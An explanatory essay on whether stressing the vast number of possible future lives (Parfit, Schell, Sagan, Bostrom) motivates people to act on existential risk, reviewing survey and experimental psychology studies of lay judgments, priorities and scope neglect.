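# Does stressing the size of the future motivate action on existential risk?

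## The argument from the size of the future

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics and some emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence. Many people who work to reduce these risks argue that a catastrophe that killed everyone alive would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come afterwards. On this view, preventing extinction matters enormously because those future people could be very numerous and could live very well. This is the argument from the size of the future.

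Philosophers have debated since the 1980s whether the argument from the size of the future is sound. Whether it motivates people to act is a separate question. People who hear it might do more about existential risk, but they might also feel nothing in particular or find the subject so large that they stop thinking about it.

### Existential risk, longtermism and expected value

Existential risks include more than extinction. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020), an Oxford philosopher's book for general readers, defines them as risks that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Besides extinction, Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects a definition based on extinction alone, partly because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. The loss comes from extinction happening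 early, with most of the possible future still to come.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, as the philosopher William MacAskill words it in his popular book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the stronger claim that impact on the far future, roughly a century or more from now, is the most important feature of what we do today. People can reject both versions and still want to prevent extinction, since it would also kill everyone now living.

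The expected value of an action is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives is worth as much as saving a thousand lives for certain. People who argue from the size of the future usually multiply a small change in the probability of catastrophe by a very large number of lives.

### Parfit's comparison

The best-known statement of the argument comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. On the last pages of the main text, Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to compare three outcomes:

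1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100%.

Everyone agrees that peace is better than a war that kills 99% of people, and that such a war is better than one that kills everyone. Parfit asked which of these two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the first, and counting deaths supports that answer. In a world of eight billion, the war that kills 99% kills 7.92 billion people, and killing the rest adds only 80 million. Parfit believed that the difference between 99% and 100% was "very much greater".

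Parfit's reason is that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds, assuming 5,000 years of civilisation). A war that killed everyone would prevent the rest of that history, which the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could still live out.

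Parfit's comparison depends on the surviving 1% being able to rebuild. He left this condition unstated, but the notes to Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* make it explicit. If the survivors died out over a few generations, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe, and most of the gap between the two wars would vanish.

Parfit expected two otherwise different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would point to the vast reduction in possible happiness. The second group sees little value in a mere total and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would consider extinction extremely bad because the highest achievements probably lie ahead. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about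 1960. So the argument does not strictly require anyone to count future people, although most of its later advocates have done so. Psychologists have since put Parfit's comparison to members of the public, as Warren (2019) reported in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*.

### How advocates have used it

Writers used the same thought to urge action before Parfit published. Nuclear weapons made existential risk an urgent subject. Beard and Torres (2024) point out in their history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, that until the second half of the twentieth century scientists did not agree on anything that could plausibly kill everyone, except the eventual running down of the universe.

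In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) called extinction a "second death", distinct from the deaths of individual people. To separate them, he described two imaginary disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive and their descendants may one day repopulate the Earth. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so nobody dies early and the species dies out within about a lifetime.

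Schell used this to demand action. He argued that the risk of extinction might be a fraction, but the stake is infinite in human terms, and a fraction of infinity is still infinity. He concluded that we have no right to gamble and must treat the mere possibility of extinction as though it were a certainty. The argument is rhetorically powerful, but taken literally, an infinite stake makes every risk above zero equally bad. A one-in-ten danger and a one-in-a-billion danger would call for the same response, and a government with a limited budget could not choose between them.

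The astronomer Carl Sagan used a finite estimate of the number of future people. Counting deaths alone, a war that kills everyone is only about ten times worse than one that kills hundreds of millions. In *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, an article for the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) thought the difference was considerably greater because extinction would also prevent future people from being born. He assumed a static population, lifetimes of about 100 years and a span of ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes of roughly five billion people each, or some 500 trillion future people, and makes extinction about a million times worse than the smaller war. That year he also wrote about nuclear winter for a much wider public in the magazine *Parade*, and the article reached 10 million Americans, according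 to NTI's *When the People’s Astronomer Risked his Reputation*. It ended by telling readers that it was not too late to protect civilisation and the species and that no issue was more urgent, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*.

Philosophers also raised the point in the ethics of deterrence. McMahan (1986) argued that the Cold War question of whether it was better to be "red" or dead was too narrow, perhaps mainly because it left out nuclear war's effect on future generations.

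Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended the argument beyond Earth. If descendants of humanity settled the local supercluster of galaxies, which he estimated to contain 10¹³ stars, and each star supported ten billion biological humans, then every second's delay would forgo more than 10¹³ potential lives. With minds running on computers, the figure rises to about 10²⁹. Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, though some people have read these figures as a case for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, and one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He told utilitarians to simplify their theory to one rule: "Minimize existential risk!"

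The same paper helps show how much the priority of preventing extinction depends on the size of the future. Suppose that only people who exist now, or will exist anyway, matter morally, and that none of them will live to enjoy a settled galaxy. Extinction would then cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, the world population at the time. Bostrom placed a loss of that size in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, and called preventing it "a very important but not completely dominating concern". If no existing person will live to enjoy a settled galaxy, preventing extinction outranks every other problem only if possible future people also matter morally.

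Since about 2009 the argument has spread mainly through effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Beard and Torres link the growth of research on existential risk since then to this movement and its promotion of longtermism. *The Precipice* and *What We Owe the Future* both come from the movement and are written for the general public. MacAskill's case rests on the claims that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives go better. In *The case for reducing existential risks*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says that civilisation's first priority should be to survive, because it can then still solve its other problems and go on to a far better future.

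### The expected-value sum

Estimates of the size of the future depend almost entirely on assumptions about where people will live and for how long. The table shows some of the scenarios that Greaves and MacAskill take from the researcher Toby Newberry, alongside Sagan's figure and one from Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*.

| Assumptions | Future lives | Source |
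|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammalian species lasts | 10¹⁴ | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Earth only, ten million years, static population | 5 × 10¹⁴ | Sagan |
| Earth only, a billion years, one billion people at a time | 10¹⁶ | Bostrom's 2013 paper |
| Settlement of the solar system | 10²⁷ | Greaves and MacAskill |
| Settlement of the Milky Way | 10³⁶ | Greaves and MacAskill |
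| Settlement of the Milky Way, with digital minds | 10⁴⁵ | Greaves and MacAskill |

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is the most quoted of these, because he offered it as a conservative figure that leaves out space travel and digital minds. It assumes a billion people alive at any time for a billion years, each living about 100 years. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, which gives 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that some project lowers the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. One percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is therefore

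10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

or a hundred million. For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of about $4,000 to save one life by handing out bednets against malaria. Saving a hundred million lives at that price would cost $400 billion. If the sum is right, a change in risk too small for anyone to measure would be worth as much as that.

The argument's weak point is its figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which assumes that humanity survives for a billion years. Preventing one catastrophe would not guarantee that. If humanity faced a 1% risk of extinction in every century, it would last about another hundred centuries on average. With a billion people alive at a time, that amounts to 10¹¹ lives, and the same tiny reduction in risk would be worth about 1,000 lives. That is still a lot, but it no longer far exceeds the value of every other use of the money.

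Greaves and MacAskill answer that expected value includes every scenario one considers possible, and those with the most lives dominate the total. A 1% chance that the risk soon falls close to zero and the full billion years follows is enough to bring the gain back up to about a million lives. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans settle the whole Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected total. But the result then depends on small probabilities of enormous outcomes, and people who distrust expected value in just those cases will not accept it. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their case may need a controversial assumption about very small probabilities.

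### Justifying an action and moving people to it

A calculation like this can justify an action without motivating anyone to take it. Plenty of people agree that they should save more for old age but save nothing. Conversely, an official might work hard on pandemic defences out of fear for her own children, or because it is her job, without ever thinking about the distant future.

Parfit's book contains an example in which a false belief is a better motive than the truth. He had argued that a risky energy policy changes who is born later. The victims of a disaster centuries from now would never have existed under a safer policy, so the risky one is not worse for them. Parfit still thought the risky policy wrong, but he could not find the principle that explained why. He wrote that his conclusion about the victims should, if possible, be kept from the people who decide about nuclear energy.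 They would be more likely to decide rightly if they went on believing, falsely, that the policy was against its future victims' interests.

Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, draws the same distinction for existential risk. He accepts the argument and has made it repeatedly in his own work, but he questions whether practical efforts need it, since many people care only about the near future, or about themselves and their communities. Ord, by contrast, told the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* podcast that he is really motivated by how good the future could be. His testimony is much weaker evidence about the public than about Ord himself, because someone who writes a book on existential risk is not a typical listener.

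The claim that stating the argument motivates useful action involves four steps:

1. People who hear the argument come to see the loss, meaning the loss of the future as well as of the living.
2. Seeing it raises the priority they give to prevention.
3. The higher priority becomes useful and lasting action.
4. The gains from that action exceed the costs of arguing this way.

Each step can fail even if the others succeed. Schell foresaw that readers overwhelmed by the thought of billions of deaths might miss the separate loss of future generations. A reader who does see that loss may still care more about paying this year's rent. Others may make preventing extinction their top priority but do nothing about it, or give money once and lose interest. A campaign can also win committed supporters while putting off a larger number of people who would have backed the same measures for ordinary reasons.

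## What people make of a lost future

Stressing the size of the future can only motivate people who come to see that extinction would destroy a future as well as kill everyone alive. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) used a version of Parfit's comparison to test whether members of the public see this.

In an initial survey of 183 Americans, 78% said that human extinction would be bad. On seven-point scales, participants felt strongly about preventing it (an average of 6.0) and tended to think they had a moral obligation to do so (5.7). Advocates therefore do not have to persuade most people that extinction is worth preventing.

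The same participants rated how good they expected the future to be if humanity survived. They gave an average of 4.5, where 4 meant about as good as the present world and 7 meant much better. Those who expected a better future also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect). So people do connect how bad extinction would be with how good the lost future would be, but the typical participant did not expect the very good future that advocates describe.

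### Parfit's comparison as a survey question

Schubert and colleagues then asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers avoided Parfit's word "peace" because it has pleasant associations of its own, and they lowered his death toll from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible.

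Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which gap was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. The first gap is four times as large if you count only deaths. The researchers classed participants who chose the second gap as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Each participant saw one of five versions, assigned at random. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

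| Version | What participants read | UK | US | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The three outcomes and nothing else | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | The catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 80% or 100% of people become unable to have children | 47% | 29% | – |
| Long future | A reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it goes extinct | 50% | 39% | – |
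| Utopia | Humanity, if it survives, lives for a very long time in a far better world | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Without a prompt, most people gave the answer Parfit expected but thought mistaken. The researchers suspected that participants were thinking mainly about the victims, and wrote the zebra and sterilisation versions to reduce that focus. The sterilisation version, which closely resembles Schell's imaginary disaster, doubled the share of British participants who agreed with Parfit, but the rise among Americans was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.059).

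The long-future version comes closest to what an advocate would say. Participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover if many people died, but not if everyone did. This raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad by 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. A few sentences therefore changed many people's judgments, but half of the British participants and most of the Americans still did not find extinction uniquely bad.

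The utopian version had a much larger effect, but advocates could not honestly copy it, because it presented as fact that war, crime and depression would disappear and that humanity would recover from the catastrophe that killed 80% of people. Participants also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the promise of happiness may not explain the whole increase. An advocate who says only that the future might be wonderful should expect fewer than 77% to agree.

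All these shares leave out participants who ranked the three outcomes in some other order, because the researchers did not ask them about the gaps between outcomes. In Britain that was 17% of the control group, 22% of the long-future group and 13% of the utopia group. Among the Oxford students in the control group it was 34%. Because these exclusions differ between versions, the groups compared are no longer quite random. Cautiously counting everyone left out as not finding extinction uniquely bad lowers the British shares to 19% for the control group, 39% for the long-future group and 67% for the utopia group, but the pattern remains.

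Schubert and colleagues also recruited 71 people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups who named existential risk as their most important cause, and their answers were different. In the control version, 24 of the 28 people who gave the expected ranking (86%) found extinction uniquely bad without any prompt. The researchers suggest that this judgement may be a key reason people devote themselves to preventing extinction. People could also form the judgement after they enter the field, since they soon read Parfit and Bostrom, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

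The comparison measured how bad people thought extinction would be, not what they would do about it. No one had to give up anything to prevent a catastrophe. People may not even need to think extinction is much worse than the death of 80% of humanity in order to act, since someone who thinks it is only a little worse can still work hard to prevent both.

### Extinction against healthcare and education

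People who see the loss may still not give preventing extinction a higher priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied this in four American samples and one Chinese sample in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. When 185 Americans considered extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Their median answer was that the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk, compared with the 2% they thought it already spent.

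A direct comparison gave a different picture. Another 251 Americans ranked eight issues from most to least important, and extinction came sixth.

| Issue | Average rank (1 = most important) |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.6 |
| Poverty | 2.8 |
| Education | 3.5 |
| Homelessness | 4.2 |
| Law and order | 5.1 |
| Human extinction | 5.3 |
| Transport | 5.9 |
| Car crashes | 6.7 |

Participants disagreed about extinction more than about any other issue on the list. Some put it near the top and others near the bottom, which the average doesn't show.

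Low estimates of the risk do not explain the ranking. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median participant in a Chinese sample of 143 put it at 15%. Hopelessness does not explain it either, since 92% of the Americans said that humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But the median American said extinction would have to be 30% likely before preventing it should be the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

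These answers do not fit together well. Among the 185 Americans, 71% set a required likelihood above their own estimate, which implies that preventing extinction should not come first. Yet 63% of the same group had agreed that it should. At least a third must have given both answers. People do not seem to judge the risk against a fixed threshold.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In one (Study 3), half of 1,000 Americans first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. All participants then answered the same question about extinction. Considering the city beforehand lowered the median required likelihood for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

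But considering the city did not change what people wanted to do. Participants also divided limited resources between extinction risk and five everyday issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). The control group averaged 0.54 and the group that had considered the city averaged 0.64, a difference well within what chance would produce.

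Even the lower figure of 9.5% is far from what an expected value calculation would give. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so someone who would put the city first at a 10% risk should put preventing extinction first at a risk of roughly 0.001%, even if only people now alive count.

The other experiment (Study 4) taught participants this kind of reasoning directly. They spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the likelihood of an event by the size of its consequences, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most understood the lesson, with 85% getting at least two of three practice problems right. The researchers then told them to apply it to extinction. Training made little difference to the required likelihood (20%, against 22% without training) or the average priority (−0.69, against −0.68).

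The training did lower people's median estimate of the risk, from 12% to 5%. As a result, the share whose estimate was below the likelihood they required to make preventing extinction the top priority rose from 61% to 77%. The examples may have made participants more used to small probabilities. Whatever the cause, teaching the public to reason about expected value could leave more people thinking that extinction is too unlikely to be the top priority.

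Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason to doubt this. Two groups of Americans who received no lesson were surveyed two months apart on the same five issues. Their average scores, 0.54 and −0.68, fell on opposite sides of the midpoint. The group that favoured extinction risk had just read about a danger that would kill everyone in the world, while the other had just estimated how likely extinction was. In the earlier survey by Schubert and colleagues, participants rated work on extinction as somewhat more important to fund than areas such as education and healthcare (5.4 out of 7). How researchers ask the question may affect the answer more than either lesson did.

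Neither lesson mentioned the lost future. The city exercise compared two death tolls among people alive today, and the training taught a method of calculation. These null results therefore show that people do not readily give a problem higher priority when more is at stake, but they do not test the claim that future people matter.

### Lectures and book excerpts

Other psychologists have taught people that claim directly. In *The Longtermism Beliefs Scale*, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire to measure agreement with the claim. Later experiments used a version with seven statements, and participants rate each one for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now.

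People readily agree with such statements. When Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) tested a successor to the scale on 903 people, using seven-point answers, scores were so close to the top that it made no difference whether participants first thought about people 100 or 10,000 years away. On later versions, which use a slider from 0 to 100, about 20% of people give high scores for people 1,000 years away and scores at least as high for everyone later. The researchers named this pattern impartial intergenerational beneficence, meaning equal concern for future people whenever they live. In *The case for longtermism* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024), the roughly 25% of participants who endorsed longtermist beliefs also reported more concern about climate change and more support for policies against it. This correlation does not show that the beliefs caused the concern.

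Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) looked for causal evidence in three experiments with American participants, reported in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*. Some participants spent about seven minutes reading four pages of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, from the part titled "Future People Count". Others watched the first ten minutes of a lecture by MacAskill. Everyone then filled in the Longtermism Beliefs Scale and one other measure.

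The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. A random person from the treated group would outscore a random person from the control group 50% of the time if there were no effect, about 56% of the time at d = 0.2, and about 62% of the time at d = 0.43.

| Study | Medium | Effect on beliefs | Effect on the further measure |
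|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1,033 people) | Book excerpt | 0.21 | Support for legal reform: 0.06, not significant |
| 1 | Lecture | 0.43 | Support for legal reform: 0.30 |
| 2 (969 people) | Book excerpt and written reflection | 0.09, not significant | Donation: 0.21 |
| 2 | Lecture | 0.21 | Donation: 0.19 |
| 3 (844 people) | Lecture | 0.23 | Effort for a charity: no difference |

The lecture changed beliefs in all three studies, but only modestly in two. It also raised support for laws to protect people living 1,000 or more years from now. The rise was too small to be clear for laws to protect people living 100 years from now (d = 0.13).

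The results for the book excerpt were less consistent. In Study 1 it changed beliefs but not support for reform, and in Study 2 it raised donations without clearly changing beliefs. If new beliefs led to new behaviour, both should have changed in the same study. Readers in Study 2 also spent at least three minutes writing about the excerpt, and the writing itself may have encouraged them to donate.

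The donations cost participants very little. The researchers said that one randomly chosen person would receive $10, and everyone decided in advance how much of it they would give to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that pays for work to protect the long-term future. With 969 participants, pledging the full $10 cost a person about one cent on average. The choice is better evidence than a stated intention because it had a real consequence, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone would give a tenth of their salary.

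In Study 3, people could help the same charity by working instead of giving. They searched pages of digits for particular numbers, and the charity received 10 to 30 cents for each page they completed accurately. Participants could not keep the money. Those who had watched the lecture took on no more pages than those who had not. Both groups averaged about 3.4 pages out of 15.

Syropoulos and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect of the lecture on effort. The lecture raised belief scores by about 5.3 points out of 100, and people with higher scores took on more pages, about 0.04 per point. Multiplying the two gives roughly 0.2 extra pages, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.33.

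This calculation assumes that a belief someone picked up ten minutes ago influences them as much as one they have held for years. The researchers assigned the lecture at random but not the beliefs, and people who agree with longtermist statements may simply be more helpful in general. Comparing the two groups directly avoids this problem, and the difference between them was practically zero.

In Studies 1 and 2, the control group filled in a personality questionnaire while the others read or watched MacAskill, so part of the difference could have come from watching any thoughtful talk. Study 3 used a better comparison, a ten-minute philosophy lecture at Oxford on another subject, and the effect on beliefs remained.

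Participants may have guessed what the researchers were hoping for. One statement on the scale, "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time", is almost exactly MacAskill's definition of longtermism, so someone who has just heard him argue for it can easily see which end of the slider the researchers would like. Comparing these participants with viewers of the Oxford lecture does not solve this problem, because those viewers had no such hint. Moving a slider to please a researcher takes almost no effort, and pledging a lottery prize costs about a cent. Searching page after page of digits is more tedious, and hearing MacAskill made no difference on that task.

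### How far ahead people's concern reaches

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives depends on people a billion years away counting as much as anyone else. In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked Americans how many 25-year generations ahead we should consider in collective decisions. The average answer was nine, or about 225 years, and eight for government decisions, excluding the minority with equal concern for all future people. The answers varied so widely that a few large ones probably pulled both averages up. Even the people with equal concern gave averages of only 19 generations for collective decisions and 14 for government decisions.

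Law and colleagues also tried to extend this range. Participants imagined picking up broken glass on a hiking trail so nobody would be hurt, then read and wrote about arguments that future people matter whenever they live. Their concern for future generations rose modestly compared with people who did no exercise (an effect of 0.33, on a measure similar to d). The researchers estimated that participants' moral concern reached about 1,000 years ahead instead of 250.

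That is a large change in outlook, but a thousand years is only a small part of the future that the argument describes. On Bostrom's assumptions, it would contain 10¹⁰ lives, or one in a million of the 10¹⁶. Someone whose concern ended there could still care a good deal about extinction, since ten billion lives is more than the number of people now alive, but the astronomical totals would not add to that concern.

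Uncertainty limits concern as well. Law et al. (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, had 246 Americans choose between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people in the future with a probability that varied from 0% to 100%. Saving the ten has the higher expected value whenever the probability is above 10%. Participants chose the ten more often as the probability of saving them rose, and they required a higher probability the further in the future the ten lived. In later experiments by the same researchers, making people more certain that an action would work increased their concern for future generations, but raising their concern did not seem to make them more certain.

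People discount improbable benefits most heavily when they lie far in the future. This is a problem for advocates who argue from a small change in the probability of catastrophe and an enormous number of lives. They might do better to explain how a particular measure would work than to cite a larger number of people it could save.

*Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting* (2026), a manuscript not yet published in a journal, reports that the people most concerned for future generations were those who distinguished least between friends and distant strangers. Willingness to wait for a reward was a weaker predictor, so patience may matter less than it first appears. Many people may see someone in the year 3000 mainly as a stranger, and only secondarily as someone who lives later.

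### From concern to action

Career choices are a harder test than a pledge of lottery money, since much of the work on existential risk depends on people choosing to do it for a living. In *Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Predicts Interest in High-Impact, Long-Term Oriented Careers*, Law, Antoniadis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 816 people to a thought experiment adapted from *What We Owe the Future* or to no exercise. Those given the thought experiment imagined preventing harm to someone in the future and considered whether it mattered when that person lived.

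The researchers then offered three free resources from 80,000 Hours: a careers guide, one-to-one advice and a copy of *The Precipice*. The thought experiment raised participants' sense of obligation to future people from 41 to 55 out of 100 (d = 0.46), a slightly larger effect than the lecture had on beliefs in its most successful test. It had no effect on how many resources people chose.

People with more concern chose slightly more resources, about 0.3% more for each extra point of concern, whichever group they were in. Law and colleagues conclude that concern people have developed over time may matter more for careers than concern from a short exercise. They also point out that ticking a box for a free book is a crude measure of career plans. But ticking a box is easier than changing jobs, so if the exercise could not get people to do that, there is little reason to expect it to get them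 to change jobs.

Surveys by the same researchers show a similar gap between concern for future people and interest in working on existential risk. Among 970 American students, the 21% with equal concern for all future people were more interested in six of eight careers that 80,000 Hours recommends. The largest difference was in global health, where their average interest was 52 out of 100, against 37 for other students. They were also more interested in preparing for pandemics (33 against 23). But their interest in AI safety (28 against 27) and nuclear security (24 against 21) was not clearly higher. These two careers deal directly with existential risk, and Law and colleagues think the careers' association with "fear and doom" may put people off.

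In a separate sample of 750 working adults, those with equal concern for all future people rated their own jobs as more in line with longtermism than others did (51 against 41). Outside raters who read descriptions of the jobs rated the two groups' jobs about the same (37 against 38). People who care about the distant future may choose work that helps it in ways outsiders miss, or they may just like to think that the work they already do helps it.

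*Toward a psychology of intergenerational futures thinking* provides better evidence on action over time, from two studies that followed people for 12 months. Participants' concern for future generations stayed highly stable. Those with more concern reported more collective action on behalf of the future, but not more charitable giving. The studies counted donations to any charity, so they don't show whether concerned people gave more to causes that protect the future. Moral concern for others and the wish to leave a legacy were associated with both giving and collective action.

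Participants in these studies reported their own behaviour, and the researchers did not experimentally increase anyone's concern. The same pattern would appear if people who are active in politics also like to think of themselves as far-sighted. The stability of concern also does not show that a lecture has a lasting effect, because differences between people can persist for years even if the boost from a ten-minute video disappears within a week. Syropoulos and colleagues measured everything straight after their lecture and left lasting change to future research.

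Work on climate change also suggests that changing people's attitudes has only a weak effect on costly behaviour. In *Responsibility to future generations*, researchers made participants feel more responsible for future people. Participants then described themselves as more environmentally minded, but the effect on their donations was small.

Law and Syropoulos (2026) write in *The Conversation* that Americans rarely voice their concern for future people in everyday conversation or political debate, and suggest that people may therefore underestimate how much others care. If so, a campaign could help by showing people that others already share their concern, without changing anyone's mind about the future.

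### Why the experiments seem to disagree

A lecture by MacAskill changed beliefs and raised small donations, while Coleman and colleagues failed to change people's priorities. Sample size does not explain the difference. The city experiment by Coleman and colleagues had about 500 people in each group, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, about the size of the lecture's effect on beliefs in two of its three tests.

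Trade-offs probably explain more. The lecture experiments asked participants whether the law should protect people in the distant future, and agreeing took nothing away from anyone else. Coleman and colleagues had participants weigh preventing extinction against healthcare and schools. They found the same contrast among people who had received no lesson. A majority called preventing extinction the highest priority when they considered it alone, but another sample ranked it sixth of eight. Governments and donors have to choose between priorities, so the ranking is a better guide to how they will respond to advocates.

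The lessons also differed in content. MacAskill argues that future people matter morally. The city exercise and the training in expected value left people's moral views alone and tried to change how they handled numbers and probabilities, which may be harder than persuading them that future people count. If so, both sets of results are right, and the lecture might have changed the ranking, though no one tested this.

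None of these researchers directly tested whether stressing the size of the future motivates action. A direct test would involve showing people either the case for future generations or a matched lecture on another topic, asking them to rank extinction against healthcare and poverty, and checking some months later what they had done. The thought experiment about careers comes closest, because it tested whether a moral argument led to a practical step, and it found no change.

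Averages could still miss an effect that matters to advocates, because few people work on existential risk and a movement can grow by recruiting a handful of very committed members. With about 400 people in each group, the career experiment could not have detected the effect if the exercise had turned one listener in 200 towards a career in the field. If the argument works mainly by persuading a few people, surveys of the general public will keep finding little effect, and the evidence will have to come from the people it recruited.

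## Why large numbers of lives move people so little

The argument from the size of the future rests on very large numbers, such as Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives. But Coleman and colleagues found that people do not readily give a danger higher priority when it threatens more people. Other researchers have found much the same in experiments about helping birds, refugees and hungry children. They call this scope neglect, psychic numbing or compassion fade, and each term has a different implication for motivating people with large numbers.

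### Birds, refugee camps and hungry children

Scope neglect means valuing a benefit or harm with little regard to how many it affects. In the best-known example, researchers asked shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. Different groups read that this would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds saved raised the average by only 10%.

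Psychic numbing means that people feel less for each life as the number of lives at stake grows. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 students to compare government programmes. Two of these would each supply enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Nearly all the students understood that both would save the same number of lives, but 44% said it was better to save them in the smaller camp, while 14% preferred the larger camp and 42% had no preference.

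Few students mentioned practical reasons to prefer the smaller camp, such as that scarce water might start a riot in a large camp or that disease might spread faster there. One mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, several of them as a reason to help the larger camp. In a second experiment, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive each day. Even after the researchers excluded students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp, the rest sent it to small camps 93% of the time and to large camps 59% of the time.

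Compassion fade is a decrease in compassion or giving, sometimes even in the total given, as the number of people in need rises. It differs from compassion fatigue, which is exhaustion from repeated exposure to suffering. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) paid 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each for a survey and invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Students who read about one hungry child gave an average of 24.5 kronor, and those who read about two gave 21.5. The gap was wider when another group of students only said what they would give, with averages of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two.

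### Linear, flattening and falling curves

The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on both the refugee and the children studies, plots these patterns as curves, with the value people place on saving lives against the number of lives at stake. He first presented the curves in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an article on genocide, and returned to them in *Valuing life* (2024).

If every life has equal value, total value rises in a straight line with the number of lives, so eight lives are worth eight times as much as one. Slovic also accepts a curve that steepens near the end, because the last members of a group or species may be worth more than those who died before them. This resembles Parfit's view of extinction.

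People's actual judgements often follow a flattening curve. They respond to numbers of lives much as they respond to light, where a lamp that stands out in a dark room is hardly visible in a bright one. Psychologists describe this with a power law:

perceived size = k × (actual size)^β

Here k is a constant, and β is below 1 when sensitivity diminishes. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study of how people perceive death tolls from wars, in which β was 0.32. At that value, a war with ten times as many deaths seems only about twice as large.

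On a falling curve, adding people in need lowers the total response. The table compares the three shapes, with the response to one child set to 1. The flattening column uses the value of β from the war study, and the falling column uses pledges from 131 students in another experiment by Västfjäll and colleagues.

| Children in need | Linear | Flattening (β = 0.32) | Falling (students' pledges) |
|---|---|---|---|
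| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.95 | 0.63 |

Whether the curve flattens or falls matters to advocates. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are 1.25 million times as many as the eight billion people now alive. On a flattening curve with β at 0.32, they would seem only about 90 times as many, but mentioning them would still strengthen the case. On a falling curve, mentioning them could make people care less than if they had heard only about the living. The figure of 90 is only an illustration, since the war study did not involve numbers this large.

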